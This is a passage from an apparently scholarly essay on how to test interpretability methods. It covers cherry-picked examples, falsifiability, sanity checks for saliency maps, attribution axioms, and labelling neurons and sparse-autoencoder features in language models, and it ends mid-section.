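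$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{100}{k}\,0.05^{k}\,0.95^{100-k}\approx 0.74.$$

If the researcher had instead drawn four inputs at random and printed all four results, the probability that all were good would have been $0.05^4=0.00000625$.

A method that gives good-looking explanations for 80% of inputs would almost certainly produce at least four such explanations from 100 inputs, and four inputs drawn at random would all get good-looking explanations with probability $0.8^4\approx0.41$. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the method is good, divided by its probability if the method is useless. The table also covers two other numbers of inputs to choose from.

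| How the researcher got four good examples | Useless method | Good method | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew four inputs at random | 0.00000625 | 0.41 | 65,536 |
| Chose them from 20 inputs | 0.016 | About 1 | 63 |
| Chose them from 100 inputs | 0.74 | About 1 | 1.35 |
| Chose them from 200 inputs | 0.99 | About 1 | 1.01 |

A ratio of 1 means that the evidence should not change anyone's mind. If readers at first think the two methods equally probable, they should raise the probability of the good one from 50% to only 57% when the researcher chose the examples from 100 inputs, but to more than 99.99% when the researcher drew them at random. The four printed pictures could be identical in both cases. Readers also seldom know how many inputs, settings and layers the researcher tried.

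Even randomly selected examples show only how often explanations look right. Suppose a method ignores the model but still produces sensible-looking pictures for 80% of inputs. Four good random examples are just as probable from this method as from a faithful one with the same success rate, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Leavitt and Morcos cite experiments in which many heatmap methods gave nearly the same picture as before after researchers randomised the network's weights.

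Leavitt and Morcos warn that people who inspect visualisations may cherry-pick without meaning to, and compare the pictures to a Rorschach test, in which people see what they already have in mind. Even an example that a computer picks by a fixed rule can be unrepresentative. In a case that Leavitt and Morcos take from an earlier writer, a neuron responds to images of random noise, but a program that searches for the neuron's ideal input may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that activate the neuron most.

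*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies whether readers can detect selection afterwards when a lender can choose among several true statements about one applicant. In its invented example, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 does not get a loan. The lender's rule is to report the counterfactual that changes the fewest inputs. Of the five available, that is the one in which she is a man with an income of €28,000. To avoid mentioning gender, the lender could instead report the one in which she is 31 and has a permanent job and an income of €26,000.

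That statement is true, but it changes three inputs instead of two. It is cherry-picked by Hinns and colleagues' definition, because it does not rank first under the rule that was supposed to decide the choice. The lender can hide this by announcing another rule after seeing the results. If the new rule is to pick the statement closest to the applicant, measured on rescaled inputs, the convenient statement ranks first at a distance of 1.025, and the one that mentions gender is second at 1.044. Distance is a standard criterion, so the new rule does not look suspicious.

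Hinns and colleagues found that even auditors with full access to the procedure may be unable to tell cherry-picked explanations from others. Cherry-picking often changed the usual quality scores by less than they already varied among acceptable explanations. They therefore recommend making procedures reproducible and standardised over trying to detect cherry-picking. Their experiments cover only counterfactuals. But readers of a paper usually have far less access than these auditors, so a selection rule helps them most if the researchers fix it before seeing any results.

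### Naming a result that would count against the method

A claim is falsifiable if some possible result would show it to be wrong. Leavitt and Morcos demonstrate how to make a claim more falsifiable with an example about feature-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one feature, such as curves. They go through four versions:

- Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function. Nobody can test this, because "foundation" is too vague.
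- If selectivity is important, networks should contain such neurons. This could turn out false, but finding some neurons shows only that they exist.
- If selectivity is necessary for the highest accuracy, disabling selective neurons should lower accuracy. This names an experiment and a result.
- Disabling curve neurons should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If the network relies more on patterns spread across many neurons, disabling such a pattern should do more damage.

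A few pictures of curve neurons support only the second version. The fourth also says what to expect if a rival explanation is true.

Leavitt and Morcos had tested a related idea, that networks need neurons whose responses differ strongly between classes. Disabling single neurons can't settle this, because the rest of the network learned its task with those neurons present. They therefore trained networks with a penalty on this selectivity. The networks could largely do without selectivity, and some performed better with less of it, which striking examples of selective neurons had not shown.

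For explanation methods, Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness, each of which implies a result that would count against a method:

- Models that make the same predictions reason in the same way. A method fails if it explains two such models differently, or if its surrogate decides differently from the model.
- A model reasons similarly when it gives similar outputs for similar inputs. A method fails if its explanations of such cases differ.
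- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. A heatmap fails if deleting its highest-scoring parts leaves the output unchanged.

All three assumptions are open to doubt. One program can sum the numbers from 1 to 100 by adding them in turn and another by multiplying 50 by 101, and a faithful explanation should distinguish between the two. In the loan example, debt and years in the job interact, so their contributions are not independent. A method may therefore fail a test because the test's assumption is wrong, rather than because the method is bad. But if researchers state the assumption, readers can at least see what the result depends on.

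Tests also need something to compare the result with. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper proposes a similar check for AI: apply the method to copies of the network with random weights, which have learned nothing. If the explanation of the trained network scores higher on some stated measure than those of all 20 random networks, the p-value is

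$$\frac{1}{20+1}\approx0.048.$$

This is roughly the probability of such a result if training made no difference. A researcher could state in advance that the method fails if any random network does equally well. The paper calls this a low bar, since passing it shows only that the result depends on training.

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that an interpretation should be reproducible and predictive as well as falsifiable. A reproducible interpretation stays the same across repeated runs and small changes, and still holds outside the training data. A predictive interpretation lets researchers anticipate results in conditions they have not yet examined.

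They illustrate this with a model that translates English into Spanish, where the word for "the" depends on gender. In their toy training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine form. It might respond to doctors, which would suggest a bias, or simply to men. The two readings agree on everything in the training data but make different predictions about other people:

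| What the neuron responds to | Male doctor | Female doctor | Male nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Active | Active | Inactive |
| Men | Active | Inactive | Active |

One sentence about a female doctor would be more informative than a thousand random examples from the training data, which would all belong in the male doctor column and support both readings equally.

Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods by these standards. Sparse autoencoders, one of the four, break a model's activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Attention refers to the weights that determine how much a network draws on each word.

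| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of them meets all three standards. The ratings come from Lee and colleagues' reading of the literature, not from a new experiment, so the several "maybe" entries are probably the safest in the table.

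### When one example is enough

One objection is that a single example can prove that something is possible or refute a claim that something is always true. The "Posting" example shows that LIME can expose a fault in a classifier, provided somebody confirms the fault, for instance by deleting the word and running the classifier again. The applicant with eight years in the job refutes the claim that LIME is accurate everywhere, because LIME's linear model predicted an approval and the lender's model refused the application.

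This is correct, but researchers usually want to claim more than that their method worked once. Leavitt and Morcos accept that existence claims are falsifiable, and object only that they are weak. A user deciding whether to trust the next explanation needs to know how often the method works.

Jacovi and Goldberg complain that researchers keep refuting methods with single counterexamples. They consider this too easy, because an explanation simplifies the model and loses information, so it will be wrong for some inputs. They expect that no method will ever be strictly faithful and propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of inputs. By that standard, a single misleading heatmap is only anecdotal evidence against a method.

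### Axioms in place of tests

Another objection is that the mathematical proofs behind SHAP and Integrated Gradients can replace tests. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defends this position. Completeness, the adding-up property of these methods, is a theorem about Integrated Gradients, so it holds for every dataset. On this view, when two methods disagree, it usually makes little sense to ask which is correct, because the answer depends on which axioms the user prefers.

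That defence also shows the weakness of relying on axioms, since somebody has to choose them. Sundararajan and colleagues, for instance, require that two networks with identical outputs for all inputs get identical attributions, even if they compute those outputs differently. Lundberg and Lee start from different properties and arrive at a different method. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, observes that work of this kind usually concludes that only its own method satisfies all the axioms, and considers none of the axioms absolutely necessary. In the loan example, SHAP gave debt −12.5 points and Integrated Gradients gave it −11.25. Both sets of scores add up to −30, so completeness is no basis for choosing between them.

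A proof may also not apply to the version of a method that people run. *AttributionLab* (2023) notes that computing exact Shapley values is infeasible for large images and networks. The computation has to evaluate every subset of the inputs, and the number of subsets grows from eight for three inputs to more than a billion for 30. The paper also notes that several axiomatic methods break their axioms in practice.

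In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) raise a more serious problem, which is that an attribution can satisfy the axioms without answering the user's question. Suppose two lenders score applicants by income alone, and both give 20 points at £10,000 and 40 points at £30,000. The first lender adds one point for each £1,000 throughout. The second lender's score climbs to 45 at £25,000 and then falls by one point for each further £1,000. With £10,000 as the baseline, any complete method must give income +20 for both lenders, because income is the only input. An applicant who earns £30,000 would gain points from a raise with the first lender and lose points with the second, but the attribution does not show this difference. The gradient does, because it is +1 for the first lender and −1 for the second.

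Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version for methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model just adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Suppose somebody uses only an input's attribution to guess whether the output rises or falls as that input increases. Let $a$ be the lowest probability of a correct guess among models where it rises, and $b$ the lowest among models where it falls. Then

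$$a+b\le 1.$$

Tossing a coin also gives a total of 1 (0.5 + 0.5), so no way of reading the attributions is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The theorem assumes that the range of possible models is wide enough, which is normally true of neural networks, and that the baseline includes values some distance from the input.

This worst-case result shows that any such reader would fail on some models, but the reader might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks, drew 20 test examples and asked whether increasing an individual input would raise the output and whether the output depended much on that input. They found the true answers by changing the input and recording the network's output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. Gradients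 and LIME could do better on simple tables, but on images every method performed about as poorly as guessing.

A proof is much better evidence than a few heatmaps, but only for the property it proves. Someone who wants to know whether a raise would help can query the model with several higher incomes. Bilodeau and colleagues found that this can work better than complicated attribution methods.

### Models that are said to need no test

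Advocates of ante-hoc models can reply that the argument applies only to explanations that might differ from the model. They are right about faithfulness for a small decision tree, because the path through the tree is the whole computation.

But "interpretable" also implies that people can understand the model, and the form of a model doesn't guarantee this. Lipton makes this point about oversized trees, and Doshi-Velez and Kim ask whether all models in a supposedly interpretable class are equally interpretable. A tree with 4,096 leaves is a perfectly faithful explanation of itself, but finding out whether a loan officer can use it requires a test with loan officers.

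Jacovi and Goldberg go further, arguing that inherent interpretability is only a claim until somebody verifies it. They warn against taking Rudin's argument for such models at face value. Their example is attention, which some researchers regarded as a built-in explanation because the network computes and uses the attention weights. Later studies cast doubt on whether these weights faithfully reflect the network's reasoning.

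A small decision tree shows the reader its whole computation, while attention weights show only one step among many. Jacovi and Goldberg would apply the same faithfulness tests to both. A tree with three questions would be certain to do well, but attention could easily do badly, as could prototype networks that contain an ordinary network.

### Exploration before standards

Examples are also a good source of hypotheses, and none of the critics objects to using them that way. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition essential and ask only that researchers test what it suggests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical requirements.

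Examples become a problem when they are used both to suggest a hypothesis and to prove it. Suppose three heatmaps suggest that the lender's network relies on postcodes. The lender's staff could first agree that fewer than five changed decisions would count against this hypothesis, then change only the postcodes of 500 other applicants and count how many decisions change. Even if the hypothesis turned out to be wrong, the heatmaps would have been useful for suggesting something to test.

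A broader objection is that a young field should explore freely before it sets standards. *Position* answers three versions of it. One is that many current methods are so flawed that researchers should discard them rather than build theories on them. *Position* replies that it calls for clear goals and evaluations, which future methods will also need. This is convincing, since researchers can't tell which methods to discard without some way of evaluating them.

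Another version holds that quick, informal work helps practitioners sooner. *Position* answers that well-founded principles will achieve more in the long run, but this is a forecast, and people with a faulty model today may reasonably prefer a rough tool. Some tests need so little computation that practitioners don't have to choose between speed and rigor. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that several of its comparisons require no retraining and at most one run of the network.

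The third version appeals to the history of deep learning, where working methods came before theory. *Position* argues that the comparison fails because deep learning researchers could clearly measure progress by predictive performance, and explanation research has no equivalent measure. This is the strongest of the three replies. An image classifier that mislabelled a quarter of its test photographs was plainly better than one that mislabelled half, even if nobody could say why. But six good heatmaps from each of two explanation methods do not show which method is better.

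## Testing heatmaps that looked right

By 2018 there were many ways of drawing image heatmaps, and Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues observed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that visual appeal had often guided the design of new ones. They proposed destroying what a network had learned and then drawing the heatmap again. A heatmap that reflects what the network learned should change a great deal. If it stays the same, it can't help anyone find a fault in the network, however sensible it looks.

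### Two ways to destroy what a network has learned

The weight check replaces the network's weights with random numbers. A network's layers run from the bottom one, which receives the pixels, to the top one, which gives a score for each class. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layer and drew the heatmap, then randomised the next layer as well and drew it again, continuing down until the whole network was random. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others as trained.

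The label check shuffles the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a 3 may carry the label 7, and trains a new network of the same design on them. The labels no longer relate to the pictures, so the network can only memorise them. Adebayo and colleagues trained each network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of its training pictures, although it did no better than guessing on new ones. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a normally trained network. Using medical scans as an example, they argue that an explanation that stays the same when diagnoses are assigned at random does not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

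For the weight check they mainly used Inception v3, a large classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and randomised it in 17 steps. Both checks also used smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). They measured the similarity of two heatmaps in several ways:

- Spearman rank correlation orders the pixels by score and compares the two orders. It is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Adebayo and colleagues calculated it both with the signs of the scores and without them.
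- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the average, spread and pattern of the scores in small patches.
- A third measure, HOG similarity, compares the directions of the edges in the two heatmaps.

As a calibration, they compared real heatmaps with random noise, and the similarity was close to 0 on every measure.

### Which methods passed

The methods included plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input, GradCAM, and Guided Backpropagation. Gradient × Input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. GradCAM produces a coarse map from the activations of a late layer, weighted by their effect on the class score. Guided Backpropagation sends the gradient back through the network but discards negative values at every ReLU, a unit that leaves positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero otherwise.

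| Method | After randomising the weights | After shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes |
| GradCAM | Changes | Changes and breaks into pieces |
| Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients | Object still visible, signs scrambled | Digit still visible, signs change |
| Guided Backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes somewhat, still highlights most of the digit |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's heatmap by GradCAM's. In one example, a network estimated patients' ages from bone X-rays. Guided Backpropagation's heatmap for the trained network was virtually indistinguishable from the one for the same network with random weights.

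The result for Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients depends on how the heatmaps are compared. After the first few steps of randomisation, the outline of a bird was still easy to see, and the rank correlation without signs stayed high. With signs, the correlation dropped to zero almost at once. An invented image of 100 pixels shows how the two correlations can differ so much. A digit covers 20 pixels with the value 1, the other 80 are 0, and the gradient at every pixel is either +1 or −1. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 0 everywhere outside the digit and +1 or −1 inside it. Without signs, any two networks therefore have identical heatmaps, and the correlation is 1. If the signs inside the digit are random, the signed heatmaps agree on about half of its pixels, and the correlation is about 0.

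Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, had raised the question of signs in reply to an earlier version of the paper. With signed scores, Integrated Gradients passes the test. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, later confirmed that multiplying by the input carries the input's pattern into the heatmap regardless of the weights. They also found that conclusions about images do not transfer directly to text.

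On Inception v3, GradCAM's SSIM score was near the top, along with those of the two failing methods, but Adebayo and colleagues still passed GradCAM. They gave no cut-off for how much a heatmap has to change, so some of their verdicts rest on judgement as well as measurement.

### Why a failing method still draws convincing pictures

Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no trained model, so its output cannot explain one. That output still strikingly resembled some of the heatmaps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. An edge detector can trace a bird's outline without a classifier, even though the outline looks like a good reason for the label "bird".

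Part of the resemblance comes from the design of the networks. Convolutional networks apply the same small filter at every position in the image. Adebayo and colleagues analysed the simplest case, one filter followed by ReLUs whose outputs are added up. Suppose, in a made-up version with a single row of pixels, each unit computes

$$2\times\text{left neighbour}+\text{own pixel}-2\times\text{right neighbour}.$$

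Where brightness is constant, the result equals that brightness, so the unit is active. At a jump from brightness 1 to 3, the two units next to the jump get −3 and −1, so both output zero. A pixel's gradient is the sum of the weights with which it enters the active units:

| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

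The gradient is 1 in both flat areas and differs only around the jump. The heatmap therefore marks the edge even though nobody trained the filter. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that something similar happens in networks with many layers. In those networks, plain gradients did change when they randomised the weights, so the filters cannot be the whole explanation.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) showed in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that Guided Backpropagation essentially recovers part of the input image, and that this recovery is unrelated to the network's decision. This explains the method's appeal, since a partial copy of the photograph is easier to recognise than a noisy gradient. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) attributes the failure of many such methods to the way they modify the backward pass, and notes that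 methods using the ordinary gradient do not have this particular problem.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) is more charitable to these heatmaps. It argues that they show the input information the network used, not how important each pixel was. If so, they still have some value, but it is a mistake to read a bright pixel as an important one.

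### Heatmaps that change when the model does not

A method can also fail in the opposite way, by changing its explanation when the model's behaviour stays the same. Suppose the lender starts recording income as the difference from £40,000 and raises everyone's starting points from 35 to 75, so that all scores stay the same. For the rejected applicant, who earns £30,000, Gradient × Input used to give income +30 points. Now it gives −10, because the recorded income is −10 and the gradient is still +1.

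Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, ran this test on handwritten digits. They subtracted 1 from every pixel value and adjusted the constants in the network's first layer to cancel the shift:

$$b_2=b_1-w^{\top}m,$$

where $m$ is the shift, $w$ a unit's weights, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ its old and new constants. The two networks had the same weights and gave the same output for every digit, so their heatmaps should have been identical.

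Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed, while Gradient × Input failed. The result for Integrated Gradients depended on its baseline. It failed with a baseline of all zeros, because zero was black before the shift and white afterwards. It passed when the baseline was the darkest value in the data, which moves with the shift. But when the shift was a chequered pattern, Integrated Gradients failed with every baseline tested. When the shift was a hand-drawn cat, faint enough to leave the digit visible, several methods produced a heatmap of a cat as the explanation for a digit.

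Attributions arguably should change with the baseline, since comparing an income with zero and comparing it with £40,000 are both legitimate. But readers of a heatmap rarely know what zero stood for in the data. Kindermans and colleagues add that normalising the data first would undo this kind of shift for many methods, though it would not undo every possible transformation.

Guided Backpropagation passed this test but failed the weight check. This shows that a method can be unaffected by irrelevant changes to the model because it is also unaffected by most relevant ones.

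### Objections to the weight check

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of pictures can make a good method fail a sanity check. In a picture with one digit on a black background, a correct heatmap for the trained network highlights the digit. A heatmap for a random network may well do the same, because there is nothing else to highlight. The similarity between the two heatmaps is then weak evidence about the quality of the method.

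They therefore designed tasks in which the correct heatmap should differ from a random network's. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the two photographs for random networks, but only the espresso for the trained network. Their evidence is example heatmaps rather than similarity scores, so it does not show how often this happens, but it is enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on what the network has learned.

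*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) started from two tests that disagreed. Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a score back from the output layer by layer, did poorly on the weight check. But both clearly beat several gradient methods on a test that blurs the highest-scoring parts of a picture and measures how far the class score falls. At least four of the paper's authors had helped to invent LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome, but readers can check the mathematical arguments for themselves.

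Their first argument is that the similarity measures reward noise. For two patches $A$ and $B$, SSIM multiplies a fraction that compares their average scores by a second fraction that compares their patterns:

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+c}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+c},$$

where cov is the covariance of the two patches, var the variance of each, and $c$ a small constant. Random noise has a covariance of about zero, which makes this second fraction tiny. Binder and colleagues prove that, for given averages and variances, no heatmap with a covariance of zero or more can be expected to do better. They prove a similar result for rank correlation.

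Suppose a method produces the same pattern, with variance $\sigma_s^2$, before and after randomisation, but adds fresh noise with variance $\sigma_n^2$ each time. The correlation between the two heatmaps is then

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_n^2}.$$

Without noise, the correlation is 1 and the method clearly fails. With noise of nine times the pattern's variance, the correlation is 0.1 and the method appears to pass, although it depends on the model no more than before. Gradients in deep networks are notoriously noisy, which probably improved their results.

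They also argue that randomising from the top leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing built on them can respond to it either, and a faithful heatmap should leave the lake dark both times. Strong activations tend to stay influential as well. Take two equally large groups of activations, one at least ten times as strong as the other, and give them random weights in the next layer. If the strong group's contribution to a unit is positive, the probability that the weak group contributes more is at most

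$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan(10)\approx0.03.$$

Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer in such a network, the class scores before and after were clearly correlated, so a faithful heatmap did not need to change completely.

This second argument applies to partly randomised networks, so it can't explain the bone X-ray, for which Adebayo and colleagues randomised every weight. Yona and Greenfeld's point about the choice of pictures might explain it. Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model's parameters should change its explanations, but they recommend using the check only to decide whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank methods that pass.

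### Attempts to repair the check

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two new versions of the weight check. The smooth version reduces noise by averaging the heatmaps of 50 slightly altered copies of each picture before comparing them. The efficient version abandons direct comparison. It sorts a heatmap's scores into bins and calculates their entropy, a measure of how evenly they spread over the bins. The result is the relative rise in entropy after randomising the whole network:

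$$q=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)},\qquad \xi(e)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,$$

where $e$ and $\hat e$ are the heatmaps before and after, and $p_i$ is the share of scores in bin $i$. If the scores spread evenly over 4 bins before and 16 afterwards, the entropy doubles and $q=1$. Since this ignores where the scores are in the picture, a heatmap that moved from the bird to the background could get $q=0$.

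The version that averages out noise made gradient methods look considerably worse but hardly affected Guided Backpropagation. On the efficient version, Guided Backpropagation ranked above plain gradients, the reverse of the 2018 result. No method was best on every dataset and network. Hedström and colleagues also included heatmaps made of random scores as a control. These usually ranked lower on the efficient version than on the original, but they did not always rank last.

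They also checked whether each test gave stable results after small disturbances and different results after large ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the three versions of the test scored between 0.52 and 0.74. At least one new version beat the original in each of the 16 settings, by 0.001 to 0.14, but this improvement is not enough to make the rankings trustworthy.

Hedström and colleagues report that the heatmaps from every method they tested, including Guided Backpropagation, changed to some degree, so every method passed the yes-or-no test. Adebayo and colleagues had reported no change for Guided Backpropagation, and they required a substantial change for a pass. Without an agreed threshold, the same method can pass in one study and fail in another.

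A failure can therefore come from the method, the task, the order of randomisation or the similarity measure, and readers need to know all of these before they reject a method. Passing does not prove that a method is faithful either. A program that fed the network's weights into a random number generator and displayed the output as a heatmap would explain nothing, but it would pass both checks because any change to the weights would produce a completely different picture.

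### The checks in 2025 and 2026

Recent surveys and textbooks treat the checks as a minimum requirement. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* says that even the most naive method should pass the weight check, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the checks necessary but not sufficient. Dembinsky and colleagues include the weight check and the input-shift test in their 2025 catalogue of metrics.

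Researchers who propose new methods still run the weight check, but in very different ways. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses it for its original purpose, because its heatmaps can resemble the output of an edge detector. The researchers randomised all the weights and compared the original and randomised networks' heatmaps for 100 photographs. The average correlation was 0.28, and the regions the heatmaps selected overlapped by only 4% of their combined area. Randomising the whole network avoids the problem of intact lower layers. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) deals with that problem by randomising layers from the top, from the bottom and one at a time, and finds low correlations in all three cases. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten randomly chosen layers and uses batches of 32 pictures,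 so its figures are not comparable with those of the other two papers.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises only the last three layers of a network, and the heatmaps from one of its own methods hardly change (rank correlation about 1.00). The paper cites Binder and colleagues and calls the check a complementary diagnostic. Binder and colleagues' argument explains why a faithful heatmap might change little in such a test, but a correlation this close to 1 still suggests that the heatmap reveals almost nothing about what those three layers learned.

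Other papers use weak measures. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) claims to have passed the check, but its evidence is a figure in which the maps lose their structure, so the result still depends on the visual judgement that the check was supposed to replace. *LAYER* (2025), a study of low back pain, relies on a significant drop in average saliency after randomisation, but a heatmap that kept the same pattern at half the strength would also show such a drop.

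Some researchers still infer too much when a heatmap method passes the randomisation test. Heatmaps made by a random number generator would also show low correlations after randomisation, yet *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes its low correlations to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

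## Labels for neurons and features in language models

Mechanistic interpretability researchers label a model's internal parts, for example by claiming that a certain neuron detects song titles. Like a heatmap, such a label can look right but be wrong. Barez and colleagues describe early research as largely manual, with people inspecting individual neurons and reporting what they noticed, such as neurons that tracked quotation marks or brackets. Software can now label thousands of internal features at a time, but someone still has to check whether the labels are correct.

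### Labels from the top examples

A neuron produces a number, its activation, for each text the model reads. To label the neuron, a researcher runs a large collection of texts through the model, sorts them by activation and reads the top ten or so. If all ten are about cooking, the researcher labels the neuron "cooking". The researcher selects these texts by an explicit rule, so they are not anecdotal evidence in the strict sense. But ten texts out of 200,000 reveal little about how the neuron responds to the rest.

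Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this procedure on four collections with 624,712 sentences in total. BERT is a language model from 2018 whose final layer represents a sentence as 768 numbers, one per neuron. The table shows what the top sentences for neuron 221 had in common in three of the collections.

| Collection | Sentences | Top sentences for neuron 221 |
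|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | Ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | Begin with a date and report an event |
| Online novels | 198,085 | Describe somebody taking out an object, such as a walkie-talkie |

Anyone who had searched only the Quora questions would have had good-looking evidence that the neuron detects questions about songs.

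To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed people sets of ten sentences and asked whether each set had a pattern. Some sets contained the ten sentences that most activated a neuron, and others contained random sentences. A third group came from random directions. For each direction, the researchers gave the 768 neurons random weights, added up their weighted activations and took the ten sentences with the highest totals. Two people judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-ranked or random.

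| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both people found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest total along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Random directions did as well as neurons at producing clear patterns in their top ten sentences, so such a pattern is no evidence that training gave a particular neuron a meaning. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues write that they examined 25 neurons, but their counts for the four collections add up to 25, so the average probably comes from fewer neurons.

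BERT tends to place similar sentences close together, which helps to explain the patterns. Suppose it described each sentence with only two numbers, the first being the neuron's activation. Questions about songs might cluster around (3, 0) and dated events around (3, 8), so both clusters would have an activation of about 3. The ten Quora questions with the highest activations would come from the first cluster, and the top ten Wikipedia passages from the second. Each list would have an obvious theme, although the neuron would not distinguish songs from dated events. Consistent with this explanation, a simple classifier given BERT's 768 numbers for a sentence could usually identify which collection it came from.

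Some neurons do track something general, but far fewer than a search of one collection would suggest. Bolukbasi and colleagues also divided the sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. By chance, this would happen for 2 out of 5! = 120 orderings, or 1.7% of the time. It happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, and for 1.9% of pairs in all four collections. Even 1.9% is far above chance, since the probability of four independent coincidences is $(1/60)^4$, less than one in ten million.

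### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space. Each neuron may then contribute to many features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network meant to recover those directions. Its input is the activation vector $x$, which holds one layer's activations for one token.

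The encoder turns $x$ into a much longer list $z$, with one entry for each possible feature:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}).$$

In one recent experiment, a layer with 2,304 numbers got an SAE with 73,728 features. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector by adding up the features' directions $d_j$, each multiplied by its entry in $z$:

$$\hat x=\sum_j z_j\,d_j+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

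Training adjusts both halves to minimise

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j .$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which favours explanations of $x$ that use few features.

In a made-up case with two neurons, let $x=(3,4)$, and let the SAE have the three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild $x$ exactly from the first two, with entries 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with an entry of 5. With $\lambda=0.1$, the penalty is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and instead keep only a fixed number of the largest entries.

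The features still need labels, so a language model reads the texts that activate each feature most and describes what they share, much as a researcher would for a neuron. In one test of the description, known as fuzzing, the language model sees texts with some words highlighted and uses the description to decide whether those words activate the feature. The score is the probability that it ranks a correct example above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. This controlled evaluation of the label is a clear improvement on reading ten sentences. But a label can predict a feature's activations perfectly even if the feature has nothing to do with what the model learned.

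### Features from untrained models

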